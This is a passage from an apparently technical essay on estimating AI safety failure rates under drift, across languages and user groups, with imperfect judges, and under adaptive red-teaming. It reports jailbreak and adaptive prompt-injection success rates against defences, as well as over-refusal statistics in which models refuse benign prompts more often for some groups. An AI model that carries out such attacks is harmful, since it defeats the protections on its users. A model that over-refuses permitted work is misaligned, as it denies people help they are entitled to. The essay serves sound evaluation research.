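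A related test checks whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the reseller's model five simple questions, such as picking a number from a list, 50 times each. They compare the answers to each question with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source, using a chi-square test, and then combine the p-values across questions. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. The test can also raise an alarm when the reseller supplies the advertised model but has changed its settings or hidden instructions.

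All these methods detect that something has changed, but not whether the failure rate has changed. A new model could reply differently to the letter "x" and still refuse harmful requests exactly as before, while a new filter on harmful requests might not affect replies to "x". Detecting a change is therefore a good reason to repeat a safety test, but detecting none is weak evidence that the old failure rate still applies.

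### Changes in the model, the servers and the users

A failure rate can change because the developer has retrained or replaced the model, or because the provider has changed how its servers run it. Server faults can be serious even when the model stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three overlapping faults that had made Claude's responses worse. The first began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic later increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

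The other two faults affected token selection. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. For Anthropic's models, this contradicts the explanation that Tschisgale and Wulff suggest, but their experiment used OpenAI's models.

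Such a fault is hard to find. Suppose a system fails on 2% of requests normally and on 10% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 2.06%, and a tester would need nearly 400,000 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 16% were misrouted, the overall rate would be about 3.3%. The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so failures would cluster by user.

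*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) points out that many open models receive today's date in their hidden instructions, so the prompt can change each day even on a perfectly maintained server. The study tested six models on four benchmarks with everything else fixed, so that rerunning a test with the same date gave identical answers. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between correct and incorrect. For two randomly chosen dates between 2024 and 2026, the median was 6.6%, but the overall score moved by only 2.3 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out.

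Changing the date also affected safety results. On one small Llama model, it made 15–32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail. This figure covers only attacks that had succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the overall failure rate rose or fell. None of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default, so an evaluator could mistake the date's effect for drift in the model.

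Apparent drift can also come from a change in what users ask for or in how the judge scores responses. The table shows which comparisons can distinguish these causes.

| What changed | Rate on a fixed set of prompts | Rate within each type of user request | Verdicts on old, saved responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | May change | May change | Same |
| Serving | May change | May change | Same |
| Mix of users' requests | Same | Same | Same |
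| Judge | May change | May change | May change |

"Same" means the same apart from chance. The comparison within request types works only if the types are narrow enough, since users may start asking harder questions of the same type. None of the three comparisons can distinguish a change in the model from a change in how it is served. For a model with public weights, evaluators can run a saved copy on their own computer and compare the results. For other models, outsiders usually have to rely on what the provider tells them.

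### The shortage of safety data

Very few published studies repeatedly measure safety failures in deployed models. The 2023 ChatGPT study included some sensitive questions, but only on two dates and for different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. Measurements on two dates can show a difference, but not whether it came from a single jump, steady drift or frequent swings. The new refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 involved only two questions.

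None of these studies sent a fixed set of jailbreak prompts to a deployed model on a regular schedule for months. The physics experiment's schedule would be adequate for some purposes. If a jailbreak prompt succeeded 2% of the time on average and its success rate swung between 1% and 3% each day, a planned test for a 24-hour cycle would detect the swing about 97% of the time with 6,930 attempts. It would detect a swing between 1.5% and 2.5% a little under half the time. However, a provider might notice thousands of identical jailbreak attempts and block the account, which would change the failure rate the test was meant to track.

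## Comparisons across languages and user groups

A failure rate that holds steady over time can still differ between groups. Researchers can define a group by the language of a prompt, the people the prompt mentions, or the people who use the system. Each kind of group needs a separate test, because a Korean speaker may write in English about Mexican immigrants. Most studies vary the language or the people mentioned, since a tester can change either by editing text, and very few compare real users.

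### A rate that doubles although no group's rate changes

Suppose a company samples 1,000 conversations with its chatbot in July and another 1,000 in September, when students return from their holidays.

| Users | July failures | September failures | Rate in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 8 of 800 | 4 of 400 | 1% |
| Students | 12 of 200 | 36 of 600 | 6% |
| All | 20 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 2%, then 4% |

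The overall rate doubled because the company had more students in September. Neither group's rate changed, but an ordinary comparison of the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.009. Even if both groups' rates had fallen by a tenth, the overall rate would have risen from 2% to 3.6%.

Direct standardisation removes this effect by applying the same mix of users to both months. If r₁, r₂, … are the groups' failure rates and w₁, w₂, … are fixed weights that add up to 1, the standardised rate is

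R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … .

With July's mix as the standard, September's rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, the same as July's. For a forecast, the weights should come from the operational profile the company expects.

Standardisation can make an estimate less precise. The standard error of R is √Σwᵍ²rᵍ(1 − rᵍ)/nᵍ, where nᵍ is the number of attempts from group g. July's unadjusted rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Adjusting July to September's mix raises the standard error to 1.0 points, because the 200 students then account for 60% of the weight. The method also cannot estimate a rate for a group with no attempts, and a single standardised rate can hide groups whose rates changed in opposite directions.

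### Testing for a gap on matched prompts

When a tester sends the same prompts in two languages, the prompts with different outcomes are the most informative. Suppose that of 200 prompts, 40 fail in both languages, 20 fail only in translation and 8 fail only in English. The failure rates are 30% in translation and 24% in English. A test that ignored the matching would give a p-value of about 0.18. McNemar's test uses only the 28 prompts with different outcomes. If each prompt had the same failure probability in both languages, each of those 28 failures would be equally likely to occur in either language. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would then be about 0.036.

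The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test extends this to several attempts per prompt, or to broader strata such as categories of request. It compares groups within each stratum and then adds up the differences. In the chatbot example, the months are the groups to compare and the two types of user are the strata. Let stratum k have Tₖ attempts and Mₖ failures over both months, with nₖ of the attempts and aₖ of the failures in September. If the month makes no difference, the expected value of aₖ is Eₖ = nₖMₖ/Tₖ, and its variance is

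Vₖ = nₖ(Tₖ − nₖ)Mₖ(Tₖ − Mₖ) / [Tₖ²(Tₖ − 1)].

The statistic is [Σ(aₖ − Eₖ)]²/ΣVₖ, which approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For programmers, E is 400 × 12/1,200 = 4, and for students it is 600 × 48/800 = 36. Both match the observed counts, so the statistic is zero and the apparent change disappears.

Because the CMH test adds up differences, opposite gaps can cancel out. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts per language in each of two categories. English has 30 failures on privacy and 15 on fraud, while the other language has 15 and 30. The CMH statistic is again zero. The Breslow–Day test detects this pattern by asking whether the odds ratio (one group's odds of failure divided by the other's) is the same in every stratum. Its statistic is

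Σ(aₖ − Aₖ)²/Var(aₖ),

where Aₖ is the count expected in stratum k under a shared odds ratio. Here it is 12.9 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.0003. The test needs a reasonable number of failures in every stratum, so it suits categories better than single prompts. A shared odds ratio also doesn't mean equal gaps in percentage points. An odds ratio of 2 turns a 1% failure rate into 2%, but a 50% rate into 67%.

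A mixed model like Van Doren and Ford's can also compare groups. With the same kind of prompt effect uᵢ, the log-odds of failure for prompt i and group g might be

log[p/(1 − p)] = β + γᵍ + uᵢ + dᵢᵍ,

where γᵍ is the group's average effect and dᵢᵍ allows the gap between groups to differ from prompt to prompt. Many analyses leave out the last term. If the gaps do differ, the interval around γᵍ is then too narrow for a claim about new prompts.

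Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Ten languages make 45 pairs, so at the 5% level about two pairs would seem to differ even if all ten rates were equal. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/45, or about 0.001. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power by relaxing the threshold after each rejection. For large screens, the Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.05k/m, then flags the k smallest. Under suitable conditions, no more than 5% of the flagged gaps are false on average.

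### The language of the prompt

Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested two open models in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the full test set as 699 prompts in five harm categories. Human annotators judged whether each response was safe and relevant. They accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, and the acceptance rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate in English.

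The largest published gap, up to 31 percentage points in one category, was between the two models in the same language, Kiswahili. The smallest categories have 100 prompts, and even at that size a 31-point gap is at least 4.4 standard errors. The Bonferroni threshold for ten languages and five categories is about 3.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Evidence for some smaller gaps is weaker. On privacy, one model did about 8 points worse in English than in its best other language. With 148 prompts, that is roughly two standard errors, and the best of nine languages will often score this much higher by chance.

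Testers made several runs in English and Japanese and considered them consistent, but the published results use one run per language. The mix of prompts also varied by language. The Cantonese set had 148 prompts and no jailbreaks, which make up 36% of the full set and were the category where the models did worst. Without adjusting for this difference, an overall rate for Cantonese would look too good compared with the other languages.

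*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 363 scenarios in US English and Mexican Spanish, each with and without an image. Nine native speakers per language rated the responses, for 52,272 ratings. The table gives the share of ratings above the lowest level of harm.

| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
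| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |

Images made little difference overall (24.4% with an image and 26.0% without), but for Pixtral in English the rates were 45.5% and 55.4%.

Each language had its own panel of raters, so differences in strictness between panels could look like differences in safety between languages. If raters' strictness varied with a standard deviation of 0.66 in log-odds, chance differences between two panels of nine could multiply the odds of a harmful rating by anything from about 0.54 to 1.8. GPT-5's estimated odds ratio for Spanish, 0.53, would be barely outside that range, and Pixtral's, 0.38, would be well outside it.

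Ford and colleagues reply that a uniformly stricter panel could not make Pixtral and Qwen swap places. That is correct, but the swap itself is uncertain. In Spanish the two models differ by 3.6 points, or about 1.5 standard errors if the 726 responses from each model are the units of evidence. The published analysis reports more certainty because it has no term for the individual response, so it treats nine ratings of one response as nearly independent evidence. The gap between the models changes from 19 points one way to 4 points the other, a shift of more than six standard errors. Language therefore almost certainly affected the two models' ratings differently, whether or not Qwen is really worse in Spanish.

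*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Its statistical model separates a system's general robustness from the difficulty of each prompt and each language, and from an extra gap for particular prompts in particular languages. Severe mistranslations caused some of the largest extra gaps.

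Model rankings can also depend on the method of calculation. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) compared ten models in 79 languages, and nine changed rank across three ways of calculating the same quantity from the same responses. *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across seven widely spoken languages. The model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, which leaves little room for large gaps between languages.

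### The people a prompt mentions

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tests how open models respond to English prompts about different groups. One benchmark contains about 251,000 statements about 13 groups, and half of the statements are toxic. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so a group with a larger share of toxic prompts will have a higher refusal rate even if the model treats all groups alike. The paper corrects for this with direct standardisation, which averages each group's refusal rates on benign and toxic prompts, weighted by the benchmark's overall mix of the two. It then reports the observed rate minus the adjusted rate.

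With only two strata, that difference simplifies to

(the group's toxic share − the overall toxic share) × (refusal rate on its toxic prompts − refusal rate on its benign prompts).

It therefore measures how much the group's mix of prompts distorted its refusal rate. For Llama 3 8B, it ranges from −0.96 points for women to +1.16 for people with physical disabilities. The paper labels positive values "over-protection", but the figure would be zero for a group with an average mix even if the model refused that group's prompts ten times as often as anyone else's. To compare treatment, readers need the adjusted rates themselves. (The text also gives a gap of 2.16 points for a model called Teuken, while the detailed results show none above 0.88.)

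Refusal rates on benign prompts alone are more informative, because toxicity cannot explain the differences between groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of benign prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Each group had thousands of prompts, so chance cannot explain gaps this large, but differences in topic or wording might explain them.

The paper also concludes that models protect disabled people less well against abuse. Its clearest evidence comes from one model, Airavata, which produced harmful content for 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability and 2.6% of those about Asian people. In most of the other models, some other group had the highest rate.

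Gaps in refusal rates between groups also vary by model when an image shows the group. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about images of Asian people and 35.4% of those about images of Black people, while four of the six models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used chi-square tests on harmful prompts that mentioned different groups. GPT-4o's differences by gender were not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.087), but this does not show that the rates are equal.

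### Stated identity and dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) comes closer to comparing user groups, although it involved no real users. Haq and Saldías gave two open models unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions of the prompt, the imagined user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the instruction imitated African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Of the two models, only Gemma 3 12B ever refused. The table shows its results on 2,201 prompts per version.

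| Version of the prompt | Soft refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| User says he is White | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Instruction in AAVE | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Standard English, no identity | 4.3% | 4.5% |

A soft refusal is an evasive reply, such as a request for the full prompt. Outright refusals were rare (38 of 1,743). Because the prompts were unfinished sentences, many soft refusals may reflect confusion about the task more than caution about its subject.

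The difference between the Black and White versions is still striking, because only one word changed. Haq and Saldías tested it only on the 706 prompts whose outcomes varied across the six versions, which raises the gap from 8 percentage points to about 26. Their test also ignored that the versions were matched by prompt. The difference would still be significant in a matched test. The Black version had 182 more refusals than the White one, and at most 706 prompts can have had different outcomes in the two, so McNemar's statistic is at least 182²/706, or about 47. If the word made no difference, the probability of a statistic that large would be less than one in ten billion.

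The size of the effect depends on the measure used. The paper reports a 400% increase in the odds of refusal, apparently based on an odds ratio of 4.2 from a mixed model (strictly, a 320% increase). That ratio applies to a given prompt. Across all prompts the odds ratio is only about 1.5, because the model would refuse most prompts either almost always or almost never, and even a fourfold change in the odds hardly changes the refusal rates for those prompts. The overall rates of 28.9% and 20.7% are the relevant figures for forecasting refusals on a randomly chosen prompt.

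The evidence for what the paper calls a "dialect jailbreak" is weaker. Refusals were far rarer in AAVE than when the user said he was Black, but slightly more common than in standard English with no stated identity. Only Singlish had a clearly lower refusal rate than standard English. Each dialect appeared in just one instruction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the sentence used.

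To find out whether real user groups face different failure rates, an analyst would need records of actual use with reliable group labels. Because groups ask for different things, the analyst would need both raw rates, which describe what each group experiences, and rates standardised by type of request, which come closer to showing unequal treatment. If the analyst guessed users' groups from their language or names, random errors in those guesses would usually make a real gap look smaller.

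### When the judge creates the gap

A judge that makes different errors on different groups can create a gap where none exists. If α is the true success rate of attacks and TPR and FPR are the judge's true- and false-positive rates, the expected observed rate is, as before,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. One system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. These figures imply the following error rates:

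| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
| The other | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between two languages or two user groups. More attempts would only make the false gap of 14 points look more certain. If the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, the expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate (TPR − FPR), so an imperfect judge makes the gap look smaller than it is.

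Judges perform differently across languages. In the joint exercise, the model judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common reason was that the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, an error that makes a model look safer. If every Japanese disagreement had been of this kind, the judge would have understated the failure rate by about 19 percentage points, more than the difference between English and any other language. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem by using the human verdicts for their safety results.

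In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), model judges typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that model judges were best at choosing the better of two answers in European languages, followed by Asian and then African ones. Agreement also depends on the type of verdict. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed closely on refusals, but one found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to toxic prompts and the other in 1.12%. That tenfold difference is larger than the gap between any two groups in the first judge's results for that model.

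An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates for each group can recover the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, the corrected rates are (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, which both equal 0.5. The evaluator must estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group, using human-labelled responses. With 50 true successes and 50 harmless responses labelled for the first system, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even if the judge had scored millions of responses.

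## How adaptive sampling changes what a rate means

Sampling is adaptive when earlier outcomes influence which attempts a tester makes. A tester may stop after finding a failure, spend more attempts on prompts that look promising, or rewrite each prompt based on the last response. Red teamers do all of this on purpose because it finds failures faster than random sampling. But failures divided by attempts may then no longer estimate the system's chance of failure, even after correcting for a judge's errors.

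### Stopping at a failure

Suppose every attempt independently fails with probability p and the tester stops at the first failure. If that takes N attempts, the observed rate is 1/N. The chance of stopping at attempt n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average observed rate is

Σ (1/n) p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = −p ln(p)/(1 − p).

When p is 0.1, the recorded rates average 0.256, more than two and a half times the true value. One test in ten ends at the first attempt with a recorded rate of 100%. Long tests produce rates below 10%, but because no rate can be lower than zero, they cannot bring the average down to 10%.

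The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published an unbiased alternative in 1945. The tester continues until the rth failure, where r is at least 2 and fixed in advance, and estimates p as

(r − 1)/(N − 1).

The last attempt is always a failure, so the formula leaves it out. The other r − 1 failures are equally likely to occur anywhere among the first N − 1 attempts, so (r − 1)/(N − 1) is the chance, for that N, that the first attempt failed. Averaged over all values of N, that chance is p.

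In the earlier example of 20 harmful goals that took 1,000 attempts, the formula gives 19/999, or 1.9%, if every attempt had the same chance of success. This is close to the pooled rate of 2%, so pooling the goals leaves almost no bias. Averaging the 20 separate rates would not reduce the bias, and with a true probability of 2%, that average would be about 8%.

When goals differ in difficulty and the tester retries each one until it succeeds, pooling the attempts underestimates the average success probability. Suppose attempts succeed 50% of the time on half the goals and 2% of the time on the rest. The easy goals take two attempts on average and the hard ones take 50, so the pooled rate approaches 2 successes in 52 attempts, or 3.8%. Calculating a success rate for each goal and averaging those rates gives a figure that approaches 39%, which is too high. The tester could estimate the true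 average, 26%, without bias by counting only the first attempt at each goal.

A stopping rule can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests a system once and runs a second test only if the first produces a failure. If each test has probability p of producing a failure, the average observed rate is p(1 + p)/2. When p is 0.1, this is 0.055, little more than half the true value.

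A follower of de Finetti would not adjust an estimate for the stopping rule. Starting from a uniform distribution over p, one failure in ten attempts gives a probability of 2/12 that the next attempt fails, whether the tester planned ten attempts or stopped at the first failure, because the likelihood of p is proportional to p(1 − p)⁹ in both cases. This correctly describes what to believe after seeing one log, provided that the decision to stop depended only on the recorded outcomes. But if a system's p is fixed at 0.1, estimates made this way will not necessarily average 0.1 over many logs.

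### Spending attempts where failures appear

Suppose a tester has two families of prompts, A and B, and the model fails half the time on every prompt in both. The tester tries each family once, then makes a third attempt on the family that did worse, or on A if they tie. The first two attempts have four equally likely outcomes.

| First attempt at A | First attempt at B | Third attempt | A's average rate | B's average rate |
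|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| Failure | No failure | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| No failure | Failure | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| No failure | No failure | A | 0.25 | 0 |

Each family's observed rate averages 0.4375, although its true rate is 0.5. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem has two conditions:

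- **Exploit.** If the tester would choose a family when its observed failure rate is low, the tester would also choose it when that rate is higher and everything else is the same.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** If the tester does not choose a family, its exact results do not affect the choice among the others. With only two families, the theorem does not need this condition.

Each family's average observed rate is then at most its true rate, and equals it only if the number of attempts at that family does not depend on the family's own outcomes.

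The bias arises because early results affect how much more testing a family gets. A family that happens to fail often at first gets more attempts, which tend to bring its observed rate closer to the true rate, while one that happens to fail rarely gets fewer, so its observed rate tends to stay too low. The bias reverses, and observed failure rates are too high on average, if the tester favours whatever fails least, as a developer might when choosing among several versions of a system.

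In the example, the pooled rate still averages exactly 0.5, because every attempt has that chance of failing. If A instead fails 80% of the time and B 20%, and the tester breaks ties with a coin toss, A receives the third attempt 80% of the time. The pooled rate then averages 0.56, compared with 0.5 under equal testing, while the separate rates average 0.76 for A and 0.16 for B, both below their true values. In a longer test, a tester who settled on A would record a pooled rate close to 80%, which would be a poor forecast for a service whose users send both kinds of prompt equally often.

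The size of the bias depends on how eagerly the tester chases failures. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derived it for a class of allocation rules that includes UCB1. This standard rule picks the option with the highest sum of observed rate and a bonus for having had few attempts. For one of m options tied for the highest rate, the average error after T attempts, measured in standard errors, is approximately

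−σ(1 − 1/m)/√(2 ln T),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. With two families that both fail half the time, σ is 0.5 and the error is about 0.058 standard errors after 10,000 attempts. After a million attempts it is still about 0.048. The bias is therefore extremely persistent under UCB1, but in this case too small to matter much.

Sampling rules that explore less produce more biased estimates. Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy rule that always chose the option with the highest observed average. The rule could permanently abandon the best option after an unlucky start, so the bias in that option's average levelled off instead of vanishing. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more exploration reduces the bias but uses more attempts on options that rarely produce what the tester wants.

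### Rewriting the prompts

In an adaptive search, each outcome influences what the tester writes next, so the distribution of prompts shifts during the test. Suppose the system's expected failure rate is 1% on the first 100 prompts, 5% on the next 100, and 30% on all later ones. The expected pooled rate is 3% if the tester stops after 200 attempts, 12% after 300, and 21% after 600. The system is the same throughout, and these differences come only from the length of the search.

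The outcomes also have no single probability for the tester to estimate. A family of prompts has the same failure rate no matter how often the tester tries it, but a search may use each prompt only once. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because it also depends on how the tester draws out and samples failures.

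A tester can get a well-defined rate by treating each whole search as a single trial. The tester fixes the method and the budget, restarts the search from scratch on randomly chosen goals, and counts the searches that succeed. Twenty searches of 300 attempts each provide 20 observations, not 6,000. If 12 succeed, the rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 78%.

Even a well-measured success rate may not show how safe the system is. Suppose a search method succeeds against 90% of systems with elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones. A search that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a risky one, so it is useful evidence of safety. If the method succeeds against 90% and 85%, the same result is only 1.5 times as likely. Kaur concludes that a red-teaming method's value depends on how well it separates the two kinds of system, which its attack success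 rate does not measure. A team can multiply the ratios from several searches only if the searches are independent, which they are not if the team carries lessons from one to the next.

### Recording the selection probabilities

If the tester chooses at random with recorded probabilities, it is possible to undo the effect of uneven allocation. Suppose πₜ is the probability, fixed just before attempt t, that the tester will choose a particular family. Over T attempts, the inverse-weighted estimate of that family's failure rate is

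(1/T) Σ xₜ/πₜ,

where the sum covers the attempts that went to the family and xₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure counts as 1.25 if the family had an 80% chance of selection and as 5 if it had a 20% chance. Whatever happened earlier, the chance of including an attempt and the weight on it cancel out, so the estimate is right on average. It can still be erratic. With few attempts it can exceed 1, and a failure that had a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times.

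The method requires every family to have some chance of selection at every step. UCB1 does not meet this condition, because the earlier results determine its choice. Human red teamers rarely meet it either, since few could state the probability with which they chose their next prompt.

Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, address the bias during data collection instead. Testers add random noise to the results that guide each choice, so that changing any one outcome could only slightly change the probabilities of later choices. This limits the bias in each family's average without later correction, and also allows corrected p-values for hypothesis tests. Testers must use the method from the start, so it cannot correct the bias in an existing log.

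### Concentrating on failures with known weights

Inverse weighting can make adaptive sampling far more efficient than random sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate very low failure rates. Five-nines reliability means 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 attempts. Estimating that failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about ten million random attempts.

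Kim and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It relies on failures being concentrated in a small part of the input space. They took nine templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. They counted a failure when a majority vote over several answers from the same model was wrong. On one template, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

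The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw problems at random and find which ones fail.
2. Raise the probability of drawing the names and numbers that appeared in the failures, and repeat this for ten rounds.
3. Mix the resulting distribution with the original one, so that every problem keeps some chance of selection.
4. Weight each failure by P/Q, where P is the problem's probability under the original distribution and Q is its probability under the one that produced it.

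The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of problems drawn. It is unbiased if Q is above zero for every problem that could fail. The sampling probabilities can depend on earlier outcomes without biasing the estimate, because each round's probabilities are fixed before its draws.

For example, suppose 1% of problems are risky and the sampler draws them half the time. Each risky problem has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other problem 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 1,000 draws produce 50 failures, all on risky problems, the raw failure rate is 5% but the weighted estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. Random sampling would need about 50,000 draws to produce as many failures. But a single failure among the other problems would add 0.2 percentage points and triple the estimate. The method is therefore precise only if the sampler has found nearly all the places where failures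 occur.

The method cut the number of runs needed to match the precision of random sampling by a factor of up to 156.22. That figure comes from one template and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a vote over 16 answers; a vote over four gave almost no gain. Apart from that template and model, the largest gain was a factor of about 17, and a few combinations did slightly worse than random sampling. Larger votes usually helped because they removed scattered errors and left the systematic ones.

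The researchers checked the method by drawing 100 sets of samples for each configuration and counting how many of the 99% intervals contained the true rate. They reported results only where that share was within one percentage point of 99%, so the published gains leave out configurations in which the intervals were less reliable. To save money, they resampled 16 to 40 stored answers per problem instead of running the models again, so the experiment excluded any drift in the models.

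Computing the weights requires knowing the original distribution, P, which was easy to define for the templates. For jailbreaks, P would have to describe the requests and wordings that attackers will use, and no evaluator has a reliable list of those. Kim and colleagues propose extending the method to safety tests but have not yet done so. The method is most promising for ordinary use, where a company can estimate P from its logs.

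### Confidence sequences and fresh samples

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true failure probability. A tester can therefore check the results continually and stop at any time. One way to build it is to run a test martingale against every possible value of p and keep the values against which the gambler's capital is still below 20. If the capital comes from averaging over all alternative probabilities equally, the capital against p after k failures in n attempts is

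∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ / [pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ], with the integral running from 0 to 1.

For 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, this gives an interval for p from 0.7% to 4.2%. The ordinary Wilson interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, so allowing the tester to stop at any time almost doubles the width. A separate sequence for each family also remains valid when the tester allocates attempts adaptively, because it covers every number of attempts the family might receive. The observed rate is still biased, however, and the guarantee assumes that the family's failure probability is constant. In a search where the probability changes, other versions can cover its average, but that average still depends on the path the search took.

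A fresh sample is the simplest remedy and the only one here that works after an unrecorded search. The tester sets aside the search results, freezes the system and whatever the search produced, and makes a planned number of new attempts. What to sample depends on the claim:

- To estimate failures in ordinary use, the tester draws new prompts from the operational profile.
- To estimate how reliably a discovered prompt works, the tester repeats that prompt.
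- To estimate the strength of a search method, the tester applies it to randomly drawn goals that played no part in its development.

Rerunning prompts that failed also separates those that failed by chance from those that fail reliably. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each and 20 fail. If every prompt had a 2% chance of failure, rerunning those 20 once each would produce at least one failure less than half the time. If 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, all 20 would fail again.

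Fresh attempts cost money, but Nie and colleagues developed a correction that reuses the adaptive data instead. It calculates how likely the observed results were, given how the rule allocated the attempts. As Neel and Roth point out, the correction applies only to data from a specific randomised procedure, so it doesn't help with most existing red-teaming logs.

### When attackers respond to a defence

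Many security benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks. Testers can instead let an automated attacker revise its attempts after seeing whether they worked, which often gives a much higher success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of test on defences against prompt injection. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

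The design exaggerates the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks were run on 420 test cases, while the adaptive attacks were run on 40, chosen because at least one fixed attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. If only half of the 420 cases were vulnerable to any attack, a fixed attack that succeeded on 21.7% of all cases would have succeeded on 43.4% of the vulnerable ones. The choice of cases could then explain the whole increase.

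The comparison also used the most successful attack of each kind for every defence. The highest of several noisy rates is too high on average, especially when each rate comes from few cases. If six adaptive attacks all had a true success rate of 30% and independent errors, the highest of their six rates, each measured on 40 cases, would average about 39%. With five attacks and 420 cases each, it would average about 33%.

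Adaptation must still account for some of the increase. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against several defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. If fixed attacks beat a defence in 2% of the 420 cases, or about eight, their success rate on the selected 40 would be only 20% even if all eight were among them. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the average increase came from adaptation.

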